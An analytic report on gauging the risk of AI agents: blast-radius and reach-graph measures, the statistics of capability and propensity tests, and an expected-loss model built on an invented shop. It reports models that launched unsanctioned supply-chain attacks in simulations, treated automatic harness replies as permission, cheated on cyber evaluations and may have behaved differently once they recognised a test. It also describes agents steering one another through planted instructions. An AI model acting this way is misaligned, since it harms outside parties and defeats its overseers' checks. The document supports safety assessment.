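Effective reach is a set of resources, and sets are hard to compare. Parisel proposes a number instead. He argues that reviewing permissions one by one misses what an agent could do by combining them, particularly across parts of an organisation that are supposed to be separate. The measure therefore rises when an agent's permissions are far apart in the organisation.

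The calculation starts with a tree. The whole organisation is at the top, at depth 0, with divisions at depth 1, departments at depth 2, and so on down to individual resources. For any two resources, find their lowest common ancestor, the deepest unit in the tree that contains both. If its depth is *D*, the distance between two different resources is:

distance = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

*F* is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. Each resource gets a label that records whether its confidentiality or integrity matters and whether it controls or approves access. A resource also inherits the labels above it in the tree, so a file in a confidential department counts as confidential. Each label has a value of *F*, and the formula uses the higher of the two resources' values.

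With *F* = 1.75, the distances in Parisel's example company are:

| Lowest common ancestor | Depth | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole company | 0 | 1.75 × 1/2 | 0.875 |
| Operations, which contains Finance and Engineering | 1 | 1.75 × 1/8 | 0.21875 |
| Finance | 2 | 1.75 × 1/32 | 0.0546875 |

Each extra level of depth divides the distance by four, and *F* can at most double it, so sensitivity can never outweigh a difference in depth. For example, two moderately sensitive resources in different divisions are always further apart than two extremely sensitive ones in the same division.

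An agent's radius is the largest distance between the resources of any two actions it can take. One agent in the example writes audit evidence, which belongs to Operations, and reads legal holds, which belong to a separate Corporate division. Its radius is 0.875. The example company allows at most 0.5, so this agent exceeds the limit without the help of any other agent.

Parisel calls the distance a "compositional blast radius", but he says it measures structural span, not the severity of an operation. Reading a database and deleting it are actions on the same resource, so the distance between them is zero. The measure leaves out financial loss, physical safety and service availability. It also leaves out time, so an agent that can act a thousand times a second has the same radius as one that acts once a week.

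These omissions matter in the invented shop. Suppose its tree has Support, Finance and Engineering at depth 1, with the tickets in Support, the payment account in Finance, and the production database in Engineering. Suppose also that the payment account and the database both have a factor of 1.75. The assistant can read tickets and issue refunds. The lowest common ancestor of the tickets and the payment account is the whole shop, so the assistant's radius is already 0.875 without the token. Adding the token lets the assistant reach the database and destroy the shop's live data and every backup, but the radius stays at 0.875. Even if the database had the maximum factor of 2, the radius would rise only to 1.

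The measure also depends on how someone draws the tree. If the shop made Support and Finance departments of one new division, the distance between tickets and payments would fall by a factor of four, with no change in what the assistant could do. Parisel acknowledges that the results need an accurate hierarchy and labels, and he leaves methods for producing them to others.

The measure works well for finding agents that cross boundaries the organisation cares about. A company with hundreds of agents could use it to decide which to examine first, but should not treat a low radius as evidence that an agent is safe.

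### How agents extend one another's reach

An agent can also affect resources through other agents. Suppose the shop added a second assistant, which orders stock and reads a shared notes file before each order. If the refund assistant could write to that file, it could influence what the shop buys without having access to the ordering system. A customer could do the same by submitting a ticket that led the refund assistant to write a particular note.

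Bishop's paper already describes the basic pattern in a rule called "post". If one subject can write to an object and another can read it, information can pass from the first to the second, as through a mailbox. In Bishop's model this transfers information but no rights. That distinction is less secure for language models, because what a model reads can change what it requests next, and the writer may then be able to use the model's rights for their own purposes.

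Parisel builds on the same pattern. He says two agents have a "meeting" when one can write to a resource the other can read, and influence runs from the writer to the reader. When two agents communicate directly, he assumes influence runs both ways, because an agent that delegates a task also reads the result, which could contain instructions.

For each meeting, Parisel calculates the largest distance between anything the writer can write and anything the reader can read. If agents communicate directly, the calculation covers all their actions. He draws an edge between the agents only if the result reaches a threshold the organisation chooses. An agent's "effective autonomy" is its own actions plus those of every agent it can reach along these edges.

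In one of Parisel's examples, a finance agent can write wire transfers and a queue of signing authorisations. Both are in Finance, so its own radius is 0.0546875. An engineering agent reads the queue and can also read a release manifest in Engineering. Through the shared queue, the finance agent's effective radius becomes 0.21875, four times as large. Both agents stay below the company's limit of 0.5. Parisel's method still flags the pair, because the queue controls access to the manifest, so one agent can approve what the other receives. He calls this collusion, although neither agent has to intend it.

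Crediting an agent with everything its neighbours can do is deliberately pessimistic. The refund assistant might be able to leave a note for the stock assistant without being able to control what it does. Parisel calls the result worst-case exposure and says it doesn't establish that one agent can command another. In a company where most agents read the same document store, each agent's effective autonomy could include nearly everything the others can do, and an assessor would learn little from it.

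The threshold reduces this problem, but it also removes edges between agents whose resources are close together in the tree, regardless of the damage those agents could do. For example, if one engineering agent could write the instructions for another agent that deletes old databases, their resources might be so close that the threshold would remove the edge between them. The assessor can avoid this by adding edges for shared resources to the reach graph, labeling each with what the reading agent could be led to do, and keeping the ones that end in serious harm.

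### Blast radius as a quantity

Blast radius is the damage that one error or compromise can do before a new authorisation is needed. It is usually smaller than the damage possible within effective reach, because some paths include a step that somebody has to approve. To calculate it, the assessor stops following a path at any such step. If the shop's deployment system required an engineer to confirm each deletion, the database would be outside the assistant's blast radius, as long as the assistant couldn't obtain the engineer's credentials or approve the request itself.

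In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review of how to evaluate and operate such agents, Jarmak (2026) ties the blast radius to what an agent can do, which a warning in the prompt does not reduce. An instruction never to touch the production database may make deletion less likely, but it does not change the graph, so it should not change the calculated blast radius.

The assessor still has to decide how to measure the damage. The simplest way is to count the resources within the radius. Another is to estimate the loss if the worst permitted action happened to each one, and add the losses up. A further refinement subtracts whatever the organisation could recover. For a set *S* of resources, with *L* as the loss from the worst action on a resource and *r* as the fraction of that loss the organisation could recover, the measures are:

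- count = the number of resources in *S*
- gross loss = the sum of *L* over *S*
- unrecoverable loss = the sum of *L* × (1 − *r*) over *S*

The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose the shop removes the token, leaving the refund assistant able to read 10,000 customer records. Disclosing a record costs the shop $5 and can't be undone. The shop also has a maintenance agent that can delete the production database but not the backups. Losing the database for good would cost $400,000, and restoring it from the backups would recover 95% of that. The last column shows the refund assistant with the token still on its machine. The numbers are invented and cover only the records, the database and the backups.

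| | Refund assistant without the token | Maintenance agent | Refund assistant with the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 10,000 | 1 | 10,002 |
| Gross loss | $50,000 | $400,000 | $450,000 |
| Unrecoverable loss | $50,000 | $20,000 | $450,000 |

The refund assistant without the token has by far the larger blast radius when measured by count. The maintenance agent's is eight times as large when measured by gross loss, but the refund assistant's is two and a half times as large when measured by unrecoverable loss.

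Counting resources is the weakest of these measures. Adding the token raises the refund assistant's count by only 0.02% but makes both loss figures nine times as large. The count also depends on whether the assessor treats the customer records as 10,000 resources or as one table. Still, counting requires no estimate of value, and it is useful for checking whether a single system's access to one kind of resource is growing.

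Gross loss needs a separate value for each action on a resource, since reading the database and deleting it do different harm. These values fill the gap in Parisel's measure, but they are estimates that people may dispute. Unrecoverable loss comes closest to what an organisation would actually suffer, but it relies on an assumption about recovery that is easy to get wrong. The same database has an *r* of 0.95 when only the maintenance agent can reach it, and an *r* of 0 when the refund assistant holds the token, because the token also allows the backups to be deleted. The assessor must therefore calculate effective reach before setting *r*. Jarmak warns that a recovery procedure can pass its tests while depending on credentials whose compromise would also destroy the means of recovery.

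An untested restore may also fail, so an assessor should report both gross and unrecoverable loss, along with the date of the last successful restore.

The table omits refunds and emails because their totals can't be calculated from a graph of permissions. Each refund is at most $200, but the number of refunds has no limit. A hundred wrong refunds would cost up to $20,000, and the blast radius depends on how fast the assistant issues them and how long the finance manager takes to notice and revoke its access. For connections like these, the assessor needs the rate limits from the inventory and a measured response time. Estimating expected loss also requires the probability that something goes wrong, which none of these figures includes.

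## Measuring what the model can do with that access

A path in the reach graph leads to harm only if the model can follow it and does. Capability tests check whether the model can follow the path when the tester openly sets the goal and gives it all reasonable help. For the refund assistant, the tester might tell the model to delete a copy of the production database. Propensity tests show whether the model follows such paths unprompted, by giving it ordinary tasks and counting the actions nobody asked for. The tester might give the refund assistant a thousand ordinary tickets and count how often it opened files it had no need to open.

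### What a score belongs to

Scores are usually reported under a model's name, but they also depend on the model's tools, its prompts and its budget of time or tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). They depend too on the harness, the software that runs the model in a loop, passes tool results back to it and determines when it stops. Jarmak observes that coding agents are commonly "evaluated as models but deployed as systems". A company that picks a model by its published score, then runs it in another harness on a tenth of the budget, is relying on a test of a different system.

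An assessor should record the exact model version, the tools and their permissions, the system prompt, any database the model retrieves documents from, the budget, the number of attempts, and whether the developer's safeguards were on. The assessor should also record who decided whether a run had succeeded. Jarmak describes 1,750 runs of four models on 50 tasks. One model handed in work every time, but an external check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of its trials.

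### The two-by-two test

Sharkey and colleagues treat absolute capabilities and affordances as independent, since either can grow while the other stays the same. A tester has to vary both to find out how much each contributes to a result. The smallest such test uses two models and two levels of access.

Suppose the shop is thinking of moving its refund assistant to a stronger model. The assessor builds a copy of the shop's systems and tells each model to delete the copy's production database. With wide access, the deployment token is on the machine. With narrow access, it isn't, and everything else is the same. The invented success rates are:

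| | Narrow access | Wide access | Effect of wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 5% | 30% | +25 points |
| Stronger model | 15% | 80% | +65 points |
| Effect of the stronger model | +10 points | +50 points | |

The narrow column is worth checking before doing any arithmetic. The reach graph contained no path to the database without the token, so any success in that column means the graph is missing an edge, perhaps because an internal service has an unpatched flaw.

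The main effect of the model is its average effect over both levels of access, (10 + 50) / 2 = 30 points. The main effect of access is (25 + 65) / 2 = 45 points. The interaction is the amount by which one effect depends on the other:

interaction = (80 − 15) − (30 − 5) = 40 points

Moving from the weaker model with narrow access to the stronger model with wide access adds 75 percentage points. The stronger model alone adds 10, and wider access alone adds 25. The other 40 appear only when the shop makes both changes, so it would be misleading to attribute the 80% to either one. The shop could avoid most of the increase by declining either change.

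The size of the interaction also depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. Wider access multiplies the weaker model's success rate by 6 and the stronger model's by 5.3, so the interaction nearly disappears when measured as a ratio. Differences are more useful for estimating harm, because expected loss rises in proportion to the probability of success, but anyone who claims that access "multiplies" capability should still say which scale they mean.

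The test is uninformative if the task is too easy or too hard. If the weaker model succeeded 95% of the time with wide access, a stronger one could add at most 5 percentage points, and the choice of model would look unimportant.

### How many runs a difference needs

The same model often succeeds on one run and fails on the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly this many runs for each:

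*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

| True success rates | Difference | Runs needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 70% | 40 points | 21 |
| 40% and 60% | 20 points | 95 |
| 45% and 55% | 10 points | 389 |
| 47.5% and 52.5% | 5 points | 1,566 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. Interactions need even more runs, because the estimate combines the noise of all four cells. The number of runs needed in each cell to detect an interaction *I* is 7.85 times the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the four cells, divided by *I*². The shop's 40-point interaction needs about 27 runs in each cell. A 10-point interaction with the same variation in the cells would need about 430 in each, or more than 1,700 in all. An interaction always takes four times as many runs to detect as a main effect of the same size, so a test just large enough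 to detect the main effects will usually miss an interaction. Failing to find one is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

These figures assume independent runs, but runs of the same scenario tend to come out alike, so repeating a scenario adds less information than writing a new one. With *m* runs of each scenario and a correlation *ρ* between them, *N* total runs give about as much information as *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. For example, 100 scenarios run five times each, with a correlation of 0.5, are equivalent to about 167 independent runs. A tester can recover some precision by using the same scenarios in every cell and comparing results scenario by scenario, as Jarmak also recommends.

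It is easy to conclude too much from a series of failed runs. A model that succeeds 26% of the time still has about a one in twenty chance of failing ten runs in a row.

### Changing the model and keeping the access

The clearest published comparisons of this kind come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practising attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and its Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, averaged 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of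 10 attempts.

A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* quotes AISI's result that the newer version finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished "Cooling Tower", a range built around an industrial control system that the earlier version had never finished, in 3 of 10.

Ten runs of each version are too few to establish that the completion rate doubled in a month. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a *p*-value of 0.37 for 3 successes in 10 runs against 6 in 10, so a gap this large would often appear between equally good versions. Detecting a difference between 30% and 60% takes about 40 runs of each version. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. The two versions also share a name, which is a good reason to record the exact version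 tested.

Differences between leading models can be too small for any practical test to detect. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks, which test single skills, and Mythos Preview on 68.6%. Distinguishing those rates would take roughly 4,200 independent runs of each model. AISI's April post reported 73% for Mythos Preview at expert level, which would put it ahead of GPT-5.5.

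AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, gave a much clearer result. AISI built it with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberate route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Even a perfect record leaves some doubt about the true success rate, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. But chance does not plausibly explain the gap between the Astra models and Sol.

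This result also shows how easily a reach graph can miss edges, and when it does, effective reach is no longer an upper limit. In Zero Energy, the Astra models found routes that the range's designers had not put there and that Sol had not found. An assessor who draws a reach graph from intended permissions would probably have missed them too. Assessors can rely less on a graph of only known paths as models get stronger.

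The range still differs from a defended company's network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats, including that the network was small, had no cloud services or real users, and had nobody to respond to an intrusion. The goal was also narrow. The median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and cost $429 and took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, 40 runs would cost around $6,700 and $17,000 respectively, which helps explain why published tests so often stop at ten or twelve runs.

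*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models' hacking ability, found a smaller jump between the same generations. It compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on a fixed set of challenges. Astra did better on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but still failed most of the medium and hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top category. Astra's success in every run of Zero Energy therefore depends on that test as well as on the model.

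### Whether the model attacks without being asked

AISI's ranges measure capability, because the tester tells the model to attack. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, measured propensity. They gave models a difficult security challenge with a stated target. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. They then counted how often a model targeted someone outside the challenge, such as the maintainer of an open-source project whose software the target used (a supply-chain attack). They wrote 100 scenarios and ran each five times. Another language model simulated every tool and outside system, so nothing real was at risk.

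Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack of this kind in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, though GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios. Detecting a difference between 6.3% and 29.2% takes about 40 independent runs of each model. AISI had far more than that even if each scenario's five runs are counted as one, so the gap between Astra and Sol in this simulation is real.

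A model's completion rate is hard to interpret because completing an attack takes both willingness and skill. If *a* is the share of runs in which a model attempts an attack and *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the completion rate is *a* × *s*. If both models had attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and Sol had succeeded in a fifth of its attempts and Astra in nearly all, their completion rates would be about 6% and 29% despite equal propensity. The models probably did differ in propensity, because Astra took a range of unsanctioned actions more often than Sol, including early steps towards an attack. But in many runs the model was stuck on an early step until the budget ran out, so the published rates understate how often the models tried.

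OpenAI reports the opposite ranking of the two models from its own tests. It says that in realistic browsing and office settings, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls. Its system card, the developer's report on a model's tests, also covers a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and OpenAI concludes from its alignment tests that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security vendor Socket, objects that the launch announcement left out the less flattering independent findings, although the system card included them.

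Both sets of results can be correct, because OpenAI sampled ordinary work, while Souly and colleagues wrote scenarios likely to bring out one kind of misconduct and switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to block it. A model can behave worse when it is stuck on a hacking problem and can see a way out than it does on ordinary work. An assessor therefore needs a propensity test that resembles the deployment. OpenAI's office settings are closer to the refund assistant's work, but neither test involved the shop's tickets.

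### Changing what surrounds the model

A different harness can raise a model's score without changing what the model can access. Suppose the same model solves 60% of a set of puzzles in one harness and 95% in another (both figures are invented). The second harness differs only in its context management, which determines what stays in the model's limited input as a task grows long. It gives the model no additional credential, account or network connection.

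A better harness helps the model use the abilities it has, while coupling concerns what the resulting actions can affect, so this 35-point difference is not evidence that coupling matters. A developer who installs a new harness often adds tools as well, so the harness and the coupling can change together, but a test has to separate them.

Like the harness, the computation budget affects the results of an evaluation. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit. In a summary of a later study, AISI reports that raising the limit on computation changes the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks agents can solve and the apparent pace of progress at the frontier.

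Instructions can greatly change a model's behaviour without changing its access. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often gone out of scope and added one line to the prompt: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Completed attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Help Net Security's headline fits this variant better than the main runs, whose instructions listed what was in scope without explicitly excluding everything else. Adding the line is an easy and worthwhile precaution, but it didn't reduce what the model could reach, and an 8% attack rate would still be far too high for most deployments.

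The harness influenced behaviour too. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked the operator to approve a specific action in 82% of runs, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. No operator was present, so the harness returned a standard message telling the model to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs, Astra treated that message as permission. A developer who leaves such an automatic reply in an unattended agent can therefore end up approving actions that nobody has reviewed.

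Souly and colleagues chose those ten scenarios because they produced the behaviour, so the 52% attack rate in them does not show how common it is elsewhere. The comparison with and without the extra line is still valid, since both sides used the same scenarios. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) includes precautions against the circularity of choosing scenarios by their results. It varies 12 features of the environment, six of them strategic, and uses a statistical model to estimate how much each one changes the rate of unsanctioned behaviour. An assessor could use the same design with permissions as the features, for example by switching the token, the internet connection and the all-customer key on and off separately.

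If a system card gives a model's benchmark scores with and without tools, the difference shows how much search or code execution helps on that benchmark. A model that gains 20 points on mathematics questions by running code has shown that it can use code to calculate, but the gain is little evidence of what it would do with a payment account.

AISI is planning a test that varies access directly. The next version of Zero Energy will have two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. If AISI runs both Sol and an Astra model from each position, it will have the two-by-two test of model and access, on a task where the choice of model is already known to affect performance.

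### How results mislead

The plan for two starting positions came from a mistake. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's explanation that a misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, although they had no login credentials. The perfect scores therefore measure what the Astra models can do from partly inside the network, but not how often they would get that far from outside.

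Weak elicitation causes the opposite error, underestimating what a model can do. Elicitation means getting a model's best performance through better prompts, tools, harnesses and budgets. A model that fails because its harness lost track of the task may succeed when someone else runs it with a better one. AISI notes that better software, larger budgets or a human steering the agent could have improved the Zero Energy results. Underestimation matters most where a company's policy ties its safeguards to a capability threshold, because a weak test can then leave the safeguards off.

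Scores can also be too high because the model cheated. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI examined sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations by taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to achieve the goal. A run won this way is poor evidence of the skill under test, but testers should still count it as good evidence of the model's propensity to take such actions.

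When one language model simulates a network for another, it makes up the result of each command. This may be good enough to see whether a model would attempt an action, but it can't show that the action would work on real software. Souly and colleagues gave the simulating model extra tools and let it go back and fix its errors, but Astra still sometimes pointed out real flaws in the simulation.

Souly and colleagues consider the model's recognition of the test the most serious limitation. Astra sometimes said it attacked because the setting was simulated, which suggests that it might hold back when the targets are real. But it also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and some of its evidence of simulation was false. For example, it dismissed a 64-character string as synthetic, claiming that the string had 63 characters. The stated reason may therefore have been an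 excuse. Recognising a test could also make a model behave better, so a tester can't correct for recognition by adjusting the rate in one direction.

It is difficult to hide a test from the agent being tested. AISI placed the OpenClaw agent in a sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted programs, and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name and inferred who one of its operators was.

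Test environments often leave out access that the deployed system will have. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, whereas the refund assistant's machine is online. A live connection makes a test more realistic but also more dangerous. OpenAI explains that AISI turned on internet access in an earlier exercise so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would, and some of those agents then acted against real organisations.

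Forgotten access is harder to include in a test. If the shop's engineers build their test copy from the documentation, it will lack the deployment token. The stronger model might then fail to delete the database in every run, but the engineers would have tested it with the narrow access in the table, while the deployed model has the wide access. The assessor should instead build the copy from the inventory, with a dummy credential for every real one, and check the copy again whenever the inventory changes.

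## Combining capability and coupling into an estimate of harm

The reach graph shows how much a system could damage, and tests show how often a model does that damage when it has the chance. To compare deployments or decide what a safeguard is worth, an assessor needs a figure that combines both. A common choice is the expected yearly loss, which is the average loss per year over many years with the same system.

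### Deriving the formula

Suppose a system does *N* tasks a year, and each has a chance *p* of going wrong. A task goes wrong when the system starts on something its operator didn't want, either through its own mistake or because a stranger planted instructions in its input. On average, *N* × *p* tasks go wrong each year.

Most such errors do little damage. The refund assistant might try to delete a file and fail because it lacks permission. Let *q* be the chance that, once a task has gone wrong, the system completes a particular harmful action. It then completes that action *N* × *p* × *q* times a year on average, and if each occurrence costs *L*:

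expected yearly loss = *N* × *p* × *q* × *L*

The errors don't have to be independent. A faulty update might cause ten errors in one day and then none for months, which changes the timing of the losses but not their long-run average.

The formula covers one harmful action at a time. The refund assistant could delete the database, disclose customer records or pay out wrong refunds, so the assessor uses separate inputs for each action and then adds the results. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that multiplying capability, autonomy and access in every case would hide important differences between the ways harm comes about. Keeping the actions separate avoids this mistake. For example, a person can do severe harm by misusing a system that has very little autonomy, but a formula that multiplied by autonomy would score that case near zero.

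If the system can repeat an action, as it can with refunds, *L* also depends on how fast it repeats the action and how long people take to respond. Suppose a faulty assistant issues 30 wrong refunds an hour at the $200 cap, and the finance manager takes ten hours to notice (the rate and the delay are invented). Then *L* is 30 × 10 × $200 = $60,000, minus whatever customers return.

It would be convenient if capability determined some of the terms and coupling the others, but the division isn't that clean:

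| Term | What more capability does | What more coupling does |
|---|---|---|
| *N*, tasks per year | Often raises it, because people give a better model more work | Often raises it, because the system can take on more kinds of task |
| *p*, chance that a task goes wrong | Usually lowers it, because the model makes fewer mistakes | Can raise it, by letting in text from strangers |
| *q*, chance of completing the harmful action | Raises it, if the action takes skill | Raises it from zero, by opening a path |
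| *L*, loss per occurrence | Nothing, unless the model can extend its own reach | Raises it, through more authority, more speed or less reversibility |

Propensity also affects *q*, since a model that could complete the action may not attempt it. The largest effects are usually capability's effects on *p* and *q* and coupling's effect on *L*.

### The refund assistant with two models

Suppose the refund assistant handles 100,000 tasks a year, and on average one goes wrong in a way that could lead it to delete the production database, so *N* × *p* is 1. In the two-by-two test, the weaker model succeeded 30% of the time with wide access and the stronger one 80%. These rates are upper limits for *q*, because the tester asked for the deletion and here nobody does. This example assumes *q* is 0.2 for the weaker model and 0.8 for the stronger one.

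The loss depends on whether the forgotten token can also delete the backups. If it can, the shop loses its data for good. The blast-radius calculation included only the value of the data, $400,000. Adding the business the shop would lose while it rebuilt its records brings the hypothetical total to $5 million. If the token can't reach the backups, the shop restores the database within hours and loses $20,000.

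| | Backups in reach | Backups separated |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 1 × 0.2 × $5,000,000 = $1,000,000 | 1 × 0.2 × $20,000 = $4,000 |
| Stronger model | 1 × 0.8 × $5,000,000 = $4,000,000 | 1 × 0.8 × $20,000 = $16,000 |

Using the stronger model multiplies the expected loss by 4, while letting the token reach the backups multiplies it by 250. Because the effects multiply, moving to the stronger model adds $3 million a year to the expected loss if the token can reach the backups, but only $12,000 if it can't. Separating the backups reduces the expected loss by $996,000 a year with the weaker model and by nearly $4 million with the stronger one, so a shop that is about to install a better model has more reason to separate them.

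This interaction comes from multiplying the terms, so it isn't evidence that capability and coupling interact in real systems. That evidence has to come from tests that vary both.

Now suppose the stronger model also makes a tenth as many mistakes. With the backups in reach, its expected loss falls to 0.1 × 0.8 × $5 million = $400,000, compared with $1 million for the weaker model. The upgrade makes the shop safer, even though the new model is four times as likely to find and use the token after a mistake. The two expected losses would be equal if the stronger model made a quarter as many mistakes as the weaker one. Real models may well change in both ways at once, as the conflicting test results for GPT-6 Astra suggest.

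The comparison changes again if the separation is imperfect. With the error rate back at one a year, suppose the stronger model has a 5% chance of reaching the separated backups after deleting the database, perhaps through a flaw in the backup software. The average loss per deletion is then 0.05 × $5,000,000 + 0.95 × $20,000 = $269,000, and the expected yearly loss is 0.8 × $269,000 = $215,200. That is more than 13 times the $16,000 in the table, and $200,000 of it comes from the 5% chance. If the weaker model can't reach the backups at all, its expected loss is still $4,000, so the stronger model's is about 54 times as high even with the backups separated. If the stronger model's chance of reaching them were about 25%, separating the backups would reduce the shop's expected loss no more than keeping the weaker model would.

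### Why the inputs decide which factor dominates

Doubling any of the four terms doubles the expected loss, so the formula gives no extra weight to either capability or coupling. Their relative importance depends on how much each term can change. A probability can't exceed 1, so a model that already succeeds in a fifth of cases can become at most five times as likely to succeed. Losses have no such limit, and exposing all of a company's data instead of one customer's record can multiply the loss by thousands. When the harmful action is easy, as it is when a working token is stored in a readable file, coupling will usually affect the expected loss more than capability does.

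When the action is hard, *q* starts close to zero, so greater capability can raise it by a much larger factor. Suppose the shop had no forgotten token, and the assistant would have to break into the deployment system to delete anything. If the weaker model succeeded in 0.1% of attempts and the stronger one in 80%, the choice of model would change the expected loss by a factor of 800, compared with 250 for separating the backups. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models on AISI's Zero Energy range shows that jumps of this kind occur.

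An assessor should ask how hard the path to harm is before deciding where to put effort. Anyone who claims that coupling matters more than capability, or the reverse, should specify the path and the two alternatives being compared.

### How far to trust the estimate

The hardest input to measure is usually *p*. If a system completes *n* independent tasks without an error, *p* could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the refund assistant errs no more than once in 100,000 tasks would take about 300,000 tasks without an error, or three years of the shop's work. A trial of 10,000 faultless tasks would not rule out 30 errors a year. With the weaker model and separated backups, 30 errors would cost the shop $120,000 a year on average. With the backups in reach, the shop would almost certainly lose its data within the year.

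The assessor can make some decisions without knowing *p*. If two options have the same *N* and *p*, both terms cancel in the ratio of their losses. The weaker model's loss with the backups in reach is 250 times its loss with them separated, whether it errs once a year or once a decade. The assessor needs *p* only to decide whether the saving justifies the cost, or to compare models that err at different rates.

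An average also doesn't show how the losses are spread across years. The stronger model's average loss is $4 million a year, but if errors arrive independently, the shop has about a 45% chance of losing nothing in a given year and a 55% chance of losing everything in the database. A company that couldn't survive the loss should care more about the 55% than about the average. The average is also somewhat too high, because the formula adds a full loss for every deletion, even if the same data was already lost that year. Counting at most one loss a year gives about $2.75 million. For rarer events the correction is negligible.

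### The argument for limiting access first

Researchers disagree about which capabilities matter for loss of control. Stix and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI with the International AI Safety Report, both of which came out of wide consultation. Both mention deception, self-replication, AI research ability and a system's awareness of its own situation. The Safety Report adds others, including persuasion and offensive hacking, while the Code adds behaviours such as seeking power. Researchers also disagree about what each capability consists of, such as whether a system must be able to copy itself for autonomous replication to be dangerous.

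Even with an agreed list of capabilities, somebody would have to set the threshold for each. The developers' policies that Stix and colleagues reviewed in 2025 measured similar things in different ways. Anthropic's threshold for AI research was the ability to automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, whereas Google DeepMind's was based on how much a model had sped up AI development. Neither was written in terms of loss of control. Stix and colleagues also found no agreement on how to treat several capabilities that are each below their thresholds but dangerous together.

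An operator can decide whether a system needs internet access without waiting for researchers to settle any of this. Similarly, an assessor can reduce *L* without knowing *q*. Setting *q* to 1 gives an upper limit on the expected loss. For one error a year, that limit is $5 million with the backups in reach and $20,000 with them separated. The assessor needs no knowledge of the model to rely on the $20,000 limit, provided that the separation holds against whatever model the shop installs.

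This is a good argument about what to do first but a weaker one about what causes harm, because a lack of consensus on dangerous capabilities doesn't make those capabilities less important. Stix and colleagues don't claim that it does. They define a "state of vulnerability" as one in which a system has enough capability to cause loss of control and has, or could obtain, enough access. A malfunction or a misaligned goal then sets off the harm.

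In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that power is the property that matters for AI's effects. By this definition, a simple program that controls a dam has far more power than a brilliant system with no means of acting.

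In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a long causal chain separates an increase in capability from its effect on society, and that risks arise when somebody deploys a system, not when a developer trains it. Individuals, companies and governments can therefore intervene at many points. They add that many of the limits on a system's power are, and should be, external to it, so the system can't overcome them by improving its own design. They conclude that controlling AI without first aligning it (getting it to pursue the goals its developers intend) "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

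*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws a similar conclusion from politics. It argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate, and much less from strategic brilliance. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government's legitimacy. The refund assistant has a little of this power over customers who trust its emails.

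The distinction between capability and power is sound, and Narayanan and Kapoor also apply it to alignment. They argue that a model needs to know a lot about the user and the context to judge whether a request is harmful, but giving it that information goes against least privilege and creates new ways for data to leak. In the formula, providing the information lowers *p* or *q* but raises *L*, so the product could rise or fall.

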